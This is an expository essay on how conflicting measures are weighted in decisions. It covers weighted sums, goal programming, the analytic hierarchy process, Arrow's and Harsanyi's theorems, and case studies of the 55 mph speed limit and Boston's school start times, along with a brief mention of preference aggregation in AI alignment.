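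If readers have weight w and swimmers have weight 1 − w, the library scores 10w, the pool 10(1 − w) and the shared building 4. The shared building outscores the library only if w is below 0.4, and outscores the pool only if w is above 0.6, so no weight gives it the highest score. As w rises past 0.5, the program switches from the pool to the library.

On a graph, the straight line between the library and the pool passes through (5, 5), and the shared building lies below that line, so a weighted sum can never select it. This doesn't matter if the council can mix its options, for example by building libraries in half of its towns and pools in the other half, which gives each group an average of 5. If the council has only one site, it can't mix them. Tossing a coin would also give each group 5 on average, but one group would end up with nothing. A councillor may prefer the shared building for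 that reason, which a weighted sum of the two scores can't take into account.

### Limits, priorities and targets

Other rules can select the shared building, as the next table shows.

| Rule | Council's choice |
|---|---|
| Best for readers, with at least 3 for swimmers | Shared building |
| Best for readers, with at least 5 for swimmers | Pool |
| Readers first, swimmers only to break ties | Library |
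| Smallest total shortfall from targets of 6 and 6 | Shared building |
| Smallest total shortfall from targets of 10 and 10 | Library or pool |
| Largest sum of the square roots of the scores | Shared building |

The rules in the first two rows limit every measure but one and optimise the remaining one. This assumes that somebody can say how much of each limited measure is enough, and that going beyond the limit has no value. The method is convenient when a limit really exists, such as the minimum strength of a bridge. But many limits are choices, and these imply a rate of exchange between measures, just as weights do.

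If the pump workshop's owner requires at least 20 repair kits a week, her best profit falls from $2,000 to $1,900. Each kit therefore costs her $5 of profit (the shadow price of the limit), as does each further kit up to the 60th. If the goodwill from a kit is worth $8 to her, she should make 60, and if it is worth $3, she should make none. Her limit of 20 makes sense only if the first 20 kits each do more for her customers than each of the next 40, or if the goodwill is worth exactly $5.

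A fixed budget works the same way. Schwarz and colleagues give the example of an official with $200 million who ranks the dams he can afford by power output. If the best of them produces 400 megawatts and a $205 million dam would produce 600, the rule rejects the larger dam. That is right if the extra $5 million doesn't exist, but strange if somebody picked $200 million because it was a round number.

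Strict priority ranks options on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. It assumes that no gain on the second measure, however large, can make up for the smallest loss on the first. Nobody runs a railway with safety first in this sense, although people often say that safety comes first. Trains are safest when they stay in the station, so strict priority for safety would mean running none. If the first measure is precise, ties are rare, so the other measures hardly ever affect the choice.

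Ignoring small differences in the most important measure can produce circular preferences. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have infection rates of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 per thousand patients and charge $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 for an operation. An insurer prefers the hospital with the lower infection rate, unless the rates differ by less than 0.5, in which case it prefers the cheaper one. It therefore prefers B to A and C to B on price, but A to C because their infection rates differ by 0.8.

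In goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper named in 1961, the planner sets a target for every measure and the program minimises the total shortfall, with a penalty for each missing unit. These penalties act as weights. The workshop can't reach targets of both $1,900 of profit and 40 kits. The program's solution is 40 kits and $1,800 of profit if the penalty for a missing kit is more than $5, and 20 kits and $1,900 of profit if it is less.

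The targets also affect the result, as the council's choice shows. Low targets cause a different problem. Goal programming gives no credit for exceeding them, so it can select a plan that the Pareto test would have removed. With targets of $1,500 and 10 kits, a plan for 30 pumps and 30 kits earns $1,650 and gets a perfect score. The workshop could make 35 pumps and 30 kits with the same machines and workers and earn $1,850, but that plan gets the same score.

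### Good enough

Herbert Simon, who gave satisficing its name, thought that people rarely have a real choice between a satisfactory solution and the best one, because they usually have no way to find the best. They can't list every alternative, or recognise the best one until they have seen the rest. So they set a level for each measure and take an option that meets every level. Schwarz and colleagues say that the usual standard is to do better than before, and that an analyst short of time may have nothing else to offer.

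Setting levels can also be the best policy when searching is expensive. Suppose a firm looks at one supplier at a time, each equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and each look costs $2. If the firm already has an offer worth s dollars, another look improves on it by (100 − s)²/200 dollars on average. This equals $2 when s is 80, so the firm should accept the first supplier worth at least $80, which takes five looks on average. If a look costs only 50 cents, the firm should wait for a supplier worth at least $90. But to calculate these levels, the firm must already have combined price, quality and reliability into a single value for each supplier.

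Schwarz and colleagues add that a satisficer doesn't have to resolve conflicts between goals. That is true of the search, but whoever sets the minimum levels has to resolve them. A council that requires at least 4 for each group has already chosen the shared building, and if it raises the requirement to 5, no option passes. When several options pass, the council may end up with whichever was proposed first.

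### Multi-attribute utility

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out a more thorough method in 1976, which Schwarz and colleagues considered far better than multiplying and dividing the measures. An analyst asks the decision-maker how much successive amounts of each measure are worth, and how much of one measure would make up for a loss on another. A councillor might say that raising readers from 0 to 4 matters more than raising them from 4 to 10. The square roots in the council's table reflect this kind of view. They give the shared building a score of 2 + 2 = 4, and the library and the pool about 3.2 each.

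The analyst sets the weights by asking whether it would be better to move safety from its worst level to its best or to do the same for cost, and how much better. Asking only whether safety matters more than cost is useless, because the answer depends on how much safety and how much money are involved. If the range of costs later widens, the weight on cost has to rise too, just as the clerk had to adjust the weight on time.

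In the simplest case, the result for measures x and y is

u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y),

where u₁ and u₂ run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and k₁ and k₂ add up to 1. Adding is legitimate only if the decision-maker's preferences between gambles depend on the chances for each measure separately, and not on which levels occur together. Keeney and Raiffa called this condition additive independence.

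A choice between two coin tosses can test whether a formula should add the scores for separate measures. Suppose an air base needs an aircraft and a pilot. On the first toss, heads brings both and tails brings neither. On the second, heads brings only the aircraft and tails only the pilot. Each toss gives an even chance of an aircraft and an even chance of a pilot, so a formula that adds their scores must rate the tosses equally. The base would much prefer the first toss, because an aircraft can't fly without a pilot. A hospital that needs only one of two generators would prefer the second kind of toss, which guarantees one, so neither the base nor the hospital should use a formula that adds the scores.

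A weaker condition is often enough to rescue the method. If the decision-maker's attitude to gambles on each measure doesn't depend on the level of the other, the formula needs only one more term:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

If an aircraft alone and a pilot alone are each worth 0.1, the extra term has a coefficient of 0.8. The toss between both and neither is worth 0.5, and the toss between one and the other is worth 0.1. With substitutes, such as the generators, k₁ and k₂ add up to more than 1, so the coefficient is negative.

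This accuracy requires a long interview, and answers can change with the wording of the questions. Two councillors can also answer carefully and honestly and get different functions. The method makes each councillor's choices consistent with his own answers, but it gives no reason to prefer one councillor's answers to the other's.

### A copy that changes the winner

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the decision-maker answers easier questions. They compare the options two at a time on each criterion and say how many times better one is than the other, on a scale up to 9. The method turns the answers into scores that add up to 1 on each criterion, and then takes a weighted average. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example with three equally important criteria.

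| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score with A, B, C | Score after adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

B wins at first, but adding an identical copy of B to the list makes A win, although nobody's judgements have changed. This happens because the scores on each criterion must add up to 1. The copy raises the total on the first criterion from 11 to 20, so a point there counts for little more than half as much as before. On the second criterion, where A is strong, the total rises only from 11 to 12. Adding the copy therefore changes the units without adjusting the weights to match, as the clerk did by entering hours instead of days.

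Saaty defended some reversals, arguing that a copy can make an option less valuable when people want it partly because it is rare. This argument hardly applies to dams, though it may apply to hats. A later version of the method divides each score by the best score on that criterion, so adding a copy has no effect. A new option that isn't a copy can still reverse the ranking. Suppose E is twice as good as B on the first criterion and as poor as C on the others. Under the later version, B leads A by 0.70 to 0.67 before E is added. Afterwards A leads B by 0.65 to 0.54, while E scores only 0.41. To prevent this, the weights must refer to fixed amounts that don't depend on which options are listed.

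### Effect per dollar

McKean argued in 1953 that the right test is generally gains minus costs, not the ratio of gains to costs, although the ratio seems to avoid the need for a rate of exchange between them. Under McKean's test, a town deciding how high to build a flood wall would choose the height that gives the largest difference between prevented damage and cost, both measured in dollars.

| Height | Cost | Damage prevented | Ratio | Gain minus cost |
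|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 2 metres | 3 | 12 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 3 metres | 6 | 17 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 4 metres | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 10 |

The lowest wall has the best ratio of benefit to cost, but compared with a three-metre wall, it would save the town $5 million on construction and cost it $12 million more in flood damage. A ratio tends to favour small projects because the first few dollars spent usually bring the most benefit. The town should add height as long as each further metre prevents more damage than it costs to build, which in this case means building to three metres.

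McKean (1961) put the rule more generally in *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs*. A government should spend more on an activity if the extra output is worth more than the other things the money could buy, and less if some of the output is worth less than its cost. If every million dollars could produce $2 million of benefit in the town's schools, the third metre of wall would prevent $5 million of damage but take $6 million of benefit from the schools, so the town should stop at two metres.

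Another defect of the ratio is that it depends on whether harm is counted as a cost or deducted from the benefits. Suppose a project brings benefits of 10, costs 4 and does damage worth 2 to the neighbours. Adding the damage to the costs gives a ratio of 10/6, or about 1.7, while deducting it from the benefits gives 8/4, or 2. Benefits minus costs is 4 either way.

Hitch and McKean (1960, quoted by CSBA) wrote in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* that there is "no all-purpose criterion", because the right test depends partly on what the decision-maker must take as given. If the budget is given, the analyst can look for the greatest effect. If the effect is given, he can look for the lowest cost. In either case, the option with the best ratio of effect to cost is also the best option. The ratio can mislead when both are free to vary, because choosing by ratio then determines how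 much to spend without considering what the effect is worth. Ratios are also useful to someone with a fixed budget and a long list of small projects, who can fund them in order from the best ratio down until the money runs out.

The argument is still current in defence planning. The Mitchell Institute's *Cost per Effect* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for comparing the costs of individual platforms, such as aircraft, instead of what whole forces achieve in a campaign. An article in War on the Rocks says the method measures how much money it takes to achieve a given outcome. That comparison is sound as long as the outcome is the same for every force. The article also warns that "cost" could mean the purchase price alone or the full cost of running the equipment over its life. Moving from aircraft to campaigns should remove some harmful suboptimisation, but if one force would win the campaign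 and a cheaper one would only delay defeat, the ratio of effect to cost won't show which to buy.

### The 55 mph speed limit

During the oil embargo, Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel. Every state had adopted it by March 1974. The Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984), a review that Congress had requested, reports that a limit of 50 could have saved up to 500,000 barrels of oil a day, compared with nearly 200,000 at 55. But officials considered the extra travel time unacceptable, so they were already weighing oil against time when they chose the limit.

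The limit turned out to save lives as well. Road deaths fell by 9,100 in 1974, and the Board attributed 3,000 to 5,000 of that to slower and more even speeds. It made these estimates for 1983:

| Measure | Effect of the limit in 1983 |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,000 to 4,000 fewer |
| Serious, severe or critical injuries | 2,500 to 4,500 fewer |
| Oil | 167,000 barrels a day less |
| Public spending on victims | $65 million less |
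| Travel time | About 1 billion hours more |

The speed limit is hard to defend on fuel savings alone. It saved 61 million barrels a year, then worth about $2 billion. Each extra hour on the road saved about 2.6 gallons, or $2 worth of crude oil, and most people value an hour at more than that. During an embargo, though, a barrel may be worth far more than its price. The yearly saving was about a tenth of the 1973–74 shortfall.

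The Board weighed the lives saved against the extra travel time by expressing both in hours. Dividing the full estimate of 1.04 billion hours by 3,000 lives gives about 350,000 hours of extra travel, or about 40 years, for each life saved. People who died in road accidents could otherwise have expected to live another 41 years on average, or about 360,000 hours. The limit therefore added about as many hours of travel as it saved hours of life.

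This comparison doesn't require a dollar value for a life, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an hour of driving isn't equivalent to an hour of lost life. The Board thought most people would agree that a year of life is worth more than a year at the wheel, and that many would find the exchange worthwhile. However, drivers are awake, while the 41 years include sleep. Counting 16 waking hours a day, the victim loses about 240,000 hours, so the limit adds nearly one and a half hours of driving for every waking hour it saves. On time alone, it is worthwhile only if an extra hour in the car is less than about 70 per cent as bad as losing a waking hour of life.

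The number of lives saved is also uncertain. If it was 4,000, the limit added 30 years of travel time for each life saved, and if it was 2,000, it added 59. *The Effectiveness of the 55 MPH National Maximum Speed Limit*, an earlier statistical study, had put the number much higher, at 7,532 in 1974 and 6,454 in 1979. Its model implies about 18 years per life if the 1979 figure still held in 1983. The Board believed no exact figure was possible, because the data on speeds and accidents in the early 1970s had gaps that nobody could now fill.

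Another judgement is whether to count very small delays. About two-thirds of personal travel was on trips where the limit added roughly three minutes or less, and studies had found that most commuters ignore delays of two to four minutes. Leaving out those minutes would reduce the time lost to about 19 years per life saved. But the limit also reduced each driver's chance of dying by only about 1 in 50,000 on average, while taking seven hours a year. An analyst who leaves out small delays because drivers don't notice them needs a reason to still count such a small change in risk, which drivers don't notice either.

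The national average also hides large differences between roads.

| Type of road | Lives saved a year | Years of travel per life |
|---|---|---|
| Rural Interstates | 525 | 97 |
| Urban Interstates and freeways | 375 | 31 |
| Rural arterials | 1,650 | 28 |
| Rural collectors | 650 | 14 |

Rural Interstates accounted for 43 per cent of the time lost in these figures and 16 per cent of the lives saved. The test of equal returns at the margin suggests a higher limit there and more effort on small country roads. This assumes that the limit on one road doesn't affect how fast people drive on others, which the Board doubted. In 1974 traffic had slowed even on some roads whose limits hadn't changed, so people who got used to 65 on the Interstate might drive faster elsewhere. The committee discussed letting states raise the limit if they made seat belts compulsory, which might have saved both time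 and lives, but it couldn't agree on a workable way to do this.

Putting a price on time gives a more definite answer, but the answer depends on the price chosen. The Heritage Foundation's *The High Cost of the 55 MPH Speed Limit* valued the billion hours at $3.65 each and compared the result with the fuel saved, which was worth less than $350 million once oil had fallen to about $13 a barrel. It called the limit a very bad bargain and dealt with the lives separately. Including them, $3.65 billion of time less $350 million of fuel comes to about $1.1 million for each of 3,000 lives. At the oil price the Board had used, the same calculation gives $550,000. The fall in the oil price had doubled the calculated cost of saving a life, although the roads were no more or less dangerous. *Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit*, a later article that completed the Board's calculations, found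 that saving a life cost much more on rural Interstates than on the other roads over a range of plausible values for time.

Drivers gave mixed evidence about what they wanted. In a 1982 Gallup poll, 76 per cent favoured keeping the limit, yet a year later, in 37 states, more than half of the drivers on 55 mph roads were breaking it. Both findings make sense if people mainly want other drivers to slow down.

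Congress had made the conflict worse by the way it measured compliance. A state could lose federal highway money if more than half of its drivers exceeded 55 mph, and a car at 56 counted the same as a car at 80, so the easiest way for a state to improve its figures was to slow the drivers who were barely over the limit. The Board recommended a points system, which is a form of weighted sum. It would count the fastest drivers more heavily and could also allow for the danger of each type of road, but someone would have had to choose the points.

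The 19 members agreed that most roads should keep the limit but disagreed about the rural Interstates, and they left that choice to Congress because they thought it depended on values. In 1987 Congress let the states raise the limit on those roads to 65 mph, and in 1995 it repealed the national limit. Most states then raised their limits, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Managing Speed*, and several reported that people were driving faster, especially those who were already well over the limit.

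## Can any theory set the weights?

More accident data would have done little to settle the committee's disagreement about the 55 mph limit on rural Interstates, because its members had not agreed how to weigh an hour of travel against a life and had no obvious source for such a weight.

Sceptics think that no theory could supply one. Their argument has four premises:

1. The measures conflict, so the best option depends on the weights.
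2. The facts do not fix the weights.
3. The people affected disagree about the weights.
4. No neutral rule can combine their different rankings into one ranking for the group.

If all four are true, whoever sets the weights is making a choice that he can't justify to people who would have chosen differently.

The first premise is true less often than it seems. Quade's *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives* (1981) describes a study of blood supplies in Greater New York. Hospitals wanted blood to be available whenever a patient needed it, but they also wanted to waste less. Most American regions kept large stocks and discarded about a fifth. In the first test of a new delivery schedule, waste fell from 20 to 4 per cent and deliveries to each hospital fell from 7.8 a week to 4.2, while blood remained as available as before. Nobody had to weigh wasted blood against deliveries, because the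 old arrangement was worse on both. The weights would have mattered only if someone had wanted to reduce waste much below 4 per cent.

The second premise is too broad. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, argued that means and ends do not differ in any essential way, because an end at one level of an organisation is a means at the next. Facts can therefore settle some weights. Suppose each minute's delay adds $4,000 to the damage from a fire, and each sprinkler inspection prevents $1,000 of damage. If a fire brigade cares only about damage, saving a minute is worth four inspections. This method works only when both measures serve the same end, so the brigade can't use it to weigh damage against firefighters' lives. Hitch thought analysts could help to clarify objectives even at high levels if they gave up "false hopes for authoritarian or external solutions."

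Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, made the best-known case for the third premise in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called planning problems "wicked", unlike "tame" problems such as those in chess, which can be stated definitively and have a clear test of success. People blame street crime, for example, on too few police, too many guns or too few jobs, and each explanation implies a different remedy. Different groups also judge the results by different values, and Rittel and Webber saw no theory of the public good that could settle which group was right.

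Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer, since people also disagree about matters of fact. Some disputes that seem to be about weights are really about facts. Two drivers who value an hour equally may disagree about a speed limit because one doubts that it saves lives. But a planner can't use a right answer that nobody can demonstrate, so much of the argument depends on the fourth premise.

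### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who had worked out how much stock to hold when demand is uncertain, published the relevant theorem in 1951. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Each voter ranks the options, with ties allowed. A rule turns these rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for the group, so that if the group puts A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it puts A at least as high as C. Arrow wanted a rule that met four conditions:

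- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter strictly prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two, and not on where anyone puts C.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.

He proved that no rule meets all four.

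Majority voting fails because it can produce a circular ranking, whether it combines people's preferences or criteria such as cost, speed and safety. For example, three residents of a town might rank a library, a pool and a car park. Ann's order is library, pool, car park; Ben's is pool, car park, library; and Carol's is car park, library, pool. Two of the three prefer the library to the pool, two prefer the pool to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the library.

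A points system avoids circles but breaks the third condition. Suppose each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second. Three voters have the order library, pool, car park, and two have the order pool, car park, library. The pool beats the library by 7 points to 6. If the last two voters then rank the library above the car park, the library wins by 8 to 7, although no voter has changed their mind about which of the library and the pool they prefer.

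Arrow's first condition is the easiest to relax when a group has to set only one weight. Suppose five people think that an hour of travel is worth $2, $5, $8, $12 and $30, and each prefers a figure closer to their own. A value of $8 then beats any other in a majority vote, because at least three of the five prefer it to any alternative. Majority voting is therefore workable for two measures, but it isn't obviously fair, since the result would still be $8 if the last person's figure were $300. With three measures the group has to set two weights, and majority votes can again go in circles.

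Arrow's theorem also applies to measures of effectiveness if an analyst knows only how each measure ranks the options. Each measure takes the place of a voter, and a measure with strict priority over the rest is a dictator. But the conditions have less moral force here, because a firm wrongs nobody by letting cost override colour, whereas a town wrongs Ben if it always ignores him. The analyst also usually knows more than the rankings. The machinery firm knew that its trucks cost $3 more than rail and saved two days. Once somebody says what a day is worth, a weighted sum ranks the options without any circles. The theorem rules out combining measures by their rankings alone, but it does not show whether $1.50 a day is the right weight.

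### Strengths of preference

The usual reply to the fourth premise is that Arrow allowed too little information. CSBA describes the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of scales. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, gives only an order, while an interval scale, such as Fahrenheit temperature, also gives the size of the differences. Arrow's voters report preferences on an ordinal scale, but they could instead score each option from 0 to 10.

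| | Library | Pool | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Carol | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 12 |

These scores fit the rankings that produced the circle, but now the pool wins, mainly because Ann likes it almost as much as the library. Adding the scores assumes that a point means the same to each resident. If Carol cares three times as much as Ann and Ben about the whole question, and her scores count triple, the totals become 28, 19 and 32, and the car park wins. Amartya Sen, an economist, proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when each person's strengths of preference can be measured but not compared between people.

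Sen also showed that the comparison doesn't have to be exact. The pool wins as long as Carol's points count for less than 1.5 times as much as the others'. Somebody who knows the three residents might be confident of that without being able to name a figure. Most people act as though they can make such comparisons, for example when they give up a seat to someone who looks more tired. So the fourth premise holds for rankings, but it fails if rough comparisons of strength are possible.

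AI developers face a similar problem when they train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If 60 users prefer one style by 1 unit of satisfaction each, and 40 prefer another by 10 units each, counting choices favours the first style, although the second would produce far more satisfaction in total. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang proved in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that standard methods, which fit a single reward to everybody's choices, can in the worst case leave average satisfaction far below what was achievable. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang showed that adding near-copies of an answer to the comparisons can change what a model learns to prefer, much as a copied option changed the winner in the analytic hierarchy process. They proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble many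 others. These results are theoretical and do not establish how often such problems occur in commercial models.

### Prices as weights

A market combines conflicting wishes without a vote. If people can pay for a faster journey or a house on a quieter street, the prices show what they will give up for speed or quiet. Cost-benefit analysts use such prices as weights.

One advantage is that every department then uses the same weights. Quade repeats an example from Hitch and McKean, in which a limit on casualties in a weapons study led to plans that spent $100 million, at the margin, to save one life. If another programme could save a life for $1 million, moving $100 million to it would save 99 more lives. Anyone who cares about lives should object to the weapons plans, whatever value they put on a life. An analyst can therefore show that two weights are inconsistent without knowing which one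 is right.

The main difficulty is whose willingness to pay should count. Suppose 1,000 households in a rich suburb would each pay $500 a year to remove a flight path, and 2,000 households in a poor district would each pay $200 a year to keep it from moving over them. The rich would gain $500,000 a year and the poor would lose $400,000, so the analysis favours moving the flight path to the poor district. The poorer households may dislike noise just as much but have less money to spend on avoiding it.

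Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar in a poor household. British Treasury guidance uses an elasticity of 1.3, so a dollar counts about 4.2 times as much (3 to the power of 1.3) for a person with a third of another's income. The poor district's loss then counts as nearly $1.7 million, and the flight path stays where it is. Economists can estimate the elasticity from data, but whether to use it is a decision about fairness. The American budget office endorsed a similar adjustment in 2023, with an elasticity of 1.4, but a new administration withdrew that guidance in 2025.

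Many goods have no market. Hitch and McKean, quoted by CSBA, remarked that there was no generally acceptable way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from enemy targets destroyed. Economists sometimes infer a price from people's choices. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them together receive an extra $10 million for a risk that kills one of them on average. This is useful evidence if the workers know the risk and could have taken safer jobs.

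When economists can't infer a price from people's behaviour, they ask people what something is worth to them. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what their households would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The implied value of a bird is 4 cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last, so a government couldn't safely use either figure as a weight. People also tend to demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In a review of 45 studies, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) found an average ratio of about seven. An analyst putting a value on quiet must therefore decide whether residents already have a right to it, which can't be determined from prices.

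### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a society's objective function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if two conditions hold. The first is that each person, and society as a whole, chooses among gambles by expected utility, which is found by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The second is that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are.

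Two coin tosses show why the result is a sum. On the first, heads gives Ann and Ben a utility of 1 each and tails gives both 0. On the second, heads gives 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and tails does the reverse. Each person has an even chance of 1 either way, so both are indifferent, and society must be too. If W(a, b) is society's value when Ann has a and Ben has b, then

½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1),

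which rearranges to

W(1, 1) − W(0, 1) = W(1, 0) − W(0, 0).

Raising Ann's utility from 0 to 1 adds the same amount to society's value whether Ben's utility is 0 or 1. The same reasoning applies to other levels, so society's value is the sum of a term for Ann and a term for Ben. This step need not hold for an air base's aircraft and pilots, because they stand for measures rather than people who are indifferent between the tosses.

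Some people reject it for Ann and Ben as well. They prefer the first toss because Ann and Ben always end up equal. Harsanyi could reply that the second toss is no worse for anybody. But those who care about equality think a society can be worse without being worse for any particular member, so they would not accept his assumption.

The theorem leaves the weights open even for people who accept every assumption. The equations don't determine how W(1, 0) compares with W(0, 1), and so whether Ann's gain matters more than Ben's. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten describes the same preferences, but his weight must then fall to a tenth, just as the clerk's weight had to fall when he entered hours in place of days. Harsanyi favoured equal weights, arguing that an impartial person would choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. To do that, she has to put Ann's life and Ben's life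 on one scale, which requires the same comparison between people that could have settled the vote on the library.

### Asking the decision-maker

An analyst can instead ask the responsible official for the weights, but this assumes that the official has stable weights to report. In 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic tested this assumption with two road-safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. Of the people asked to choose between them, 67 per cent took the safer programme, which means paying an extra $43 million to prevent 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 each. Other people saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the safer programme at $55 million.

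The researchers' explanation was that people who choose tend to go by the more important measure, here safety, while people who fill in a number focus more on the trade-off. Neither method is clearly correct. A minister could get support for an expensive safety programme by asking the public to choose, and an opponent could get the opposite result by asking for a figure.

The weights people state also respond too little to the range of the options. A buyer might give cost and safety equal weight when prices run from $10,000 to $20,000. If the range widens to $10,000 to $30,000, the buyer should double the weight on cost relative to safety. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) found that people adjusted their weights too little or not at all. Other experiments have found that people give a measure more total weight when it is split into several, such as comfort into seats, noise and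 temperature.

A careful analyst can ask the question in several ways, show the official where the answers conflict and let him revise them. This probably improves the weights, but the revised answers may depend on which conflicts the analyst pointed out. Quade warned that the analyst's influence is powerful even when decision-makers work out the weights themselves. He thought it could be better to leave the measures separate, as analysts did in a study of flood protection for the Oosterschelde, an estuary in the Netherlands. The politicians still had to trade one effect against another, but they could do so knowingly because they saw the effects of each plan side by side.

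### Options that no weight can rank

The proposals so far assume that a correct or preferred rate of exchange exists, even if it is hard to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang has used the small-improvement argument to challenge this. Suppose a council, after long thought, judges that neither a library nor a pool is better than the other. If they were equally good, adding $500 of books to the library would make it better than the pool. But the council finds that the library with the extra books is still not better than the pool, so the two original options are not equally good either.

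Chang calls such options "on a par", and regards parity as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If she is right, no set of weights can represent the council's values, because a weighted sum gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

John Broome, another philosopher, thinks vagueness explains these cases better. The word "better" may have no sharp boundary, just as no particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. On this view, a range of weights is acceptable, and one option is definitely better only if it wins under all of them. Suppose the acceptable weight for readers runs from 0.45 to 0.55, with the rest going to swimmers, and the library and pool each score 10 for their own users. Raising the library's score to 10.5 doesn't make it definitely better, because the pool still wins by 5.5 to 4.7 when the weight for readers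 is 0.45. A library that scored 13 would be definitely better, because it would win at every weight in the range.

Broome's account explains the small improvement without a fourth relation, and it is easier to use because an analyst can calculate which options are best under every weight in the range and which under only some. For example, suppose reasonable people would accept between 20 and 60 years of extra travel to save a life. They could agree to keep the 55 mph limit on rural collectors, where saving a life takes 14 years of extra travel, and to raise it on rural Interstates, where it takes 97. They would disagree only about roads where the figure is between 20 and 60. Chang replies that people treat vague cases and hard choices differently. Nobody minds tossing a coin to settle whether a borderline man is bald, but many people would think it wrong to choose a career that way.

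Under both accounts, someone who makes several choices in a row can end up worse off. The council could start with a plan for the library with extra books, switch to the pool, since neither is better, and later switch to the library without the extra books. That plan is definitely worse than the first. To avoid this, the council has to remember what it gave up, which an optimising program that compares only the current options won't do.

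### School start times in Boston

A fair procedure might give people a reason to accept weights that no theory can prove correct. Boston came close to testing this in 2017, when its schools consulted the public, used a computer to optimise their start times and put the plan to a vote.

School districts often spread start times across the morning so that one bus can serve several schools. Suppose three schools each need ten buses for an hour. If all three start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses, but if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, it needs only ten. At $100,000 a year per bus, staggering the times would save $2 million a year, but two schools would start at a time they might not want. According to *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), districts usually handle this conflict with ad hoc methods that can be expensive, unfair and even bad for students'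 health.

Their team at MIT had won a competition that the Boston district launched in 2016. The team's routing algorithm assigned students to stops, joined the stops into routes and assigned buses to the routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that this reduced the fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017. The team then used optimisation to choose start times, balancing bus costs against several of the district's aims. One was to let teenagers start later, because research had linked starts before 8 a.m. with poorer learning. Another was fairness, since the team had found that the existing schedule shared out the popular times unequally, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses with an Algorithm* (2019).

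The plan was a great improvement by the district's own measures. According to the announcement in Sleep Review, more than 94 per cent of secondary students would start at 8:00 or later, up from 27 per cent. The district had collected views from 10,000 students, relatives and staff over 18 months, and the School Committee approved the plan unanimously in December. But the plan would have changed start times at 105 of the 125 schools. Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, reports that parents, community groups and city councillors objected so strongly that the district shelved it two weeks after the vote.

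Each bus still had to serve several schools, so later starts for teenagers meant earlier ones for many younger children. Some primary schools would have begun at about 7:15 and finished in the early afternoon, when many parents were still at work. Civil-rights groups argued that low-income parents with fixed shifts would find this hardest to manage. The district aimed to share out the popular times fairly, but the same start time may inconvenience one family and cause a parent in another to lose their job.

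Kade Crockford and Joi Ito argued in the *Boston Globe* that people should not blame the algorithm for doing what school officials had asked. That is a fair defence of the program, but it also suggests that residents were asked the wrong question in the consultation. They could sincerely support later starts for teenagers and still reject a 7:15 start for a six-year-old. Quade noted that people often find it easier to agree on an action than on a goal, because they can support it for different reasons, but in Boston they found it easier to agree on the goals.

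The withdrawal doesn't show that the weights were wrong. People who lose from a change usually complain more loudly than those who gain, and a teenager who would have had another hour in bed had little reason to attend a meeting. Two procedures, a vote by the committee and a public protest, produced opposite results within two weeks. Deciding which should have prevailed requires a view about whose interests count and how much, which a procedure was supposed to provide.

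The district kept the routing algorithm and its old start times. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reports that the School Committee later adopted a policy listing the quantifiable objectives that future schedules should optimise. This makes the aims public, but listing them doesn't determine how many early starts for small children are worth one late start for a teenager. The designers thought their work was most valuable for letting officials compare the costs and effects of different policies. They had a commercial interest in that conclusion, because a company that Bertsimas founded was offering such software to other districts.

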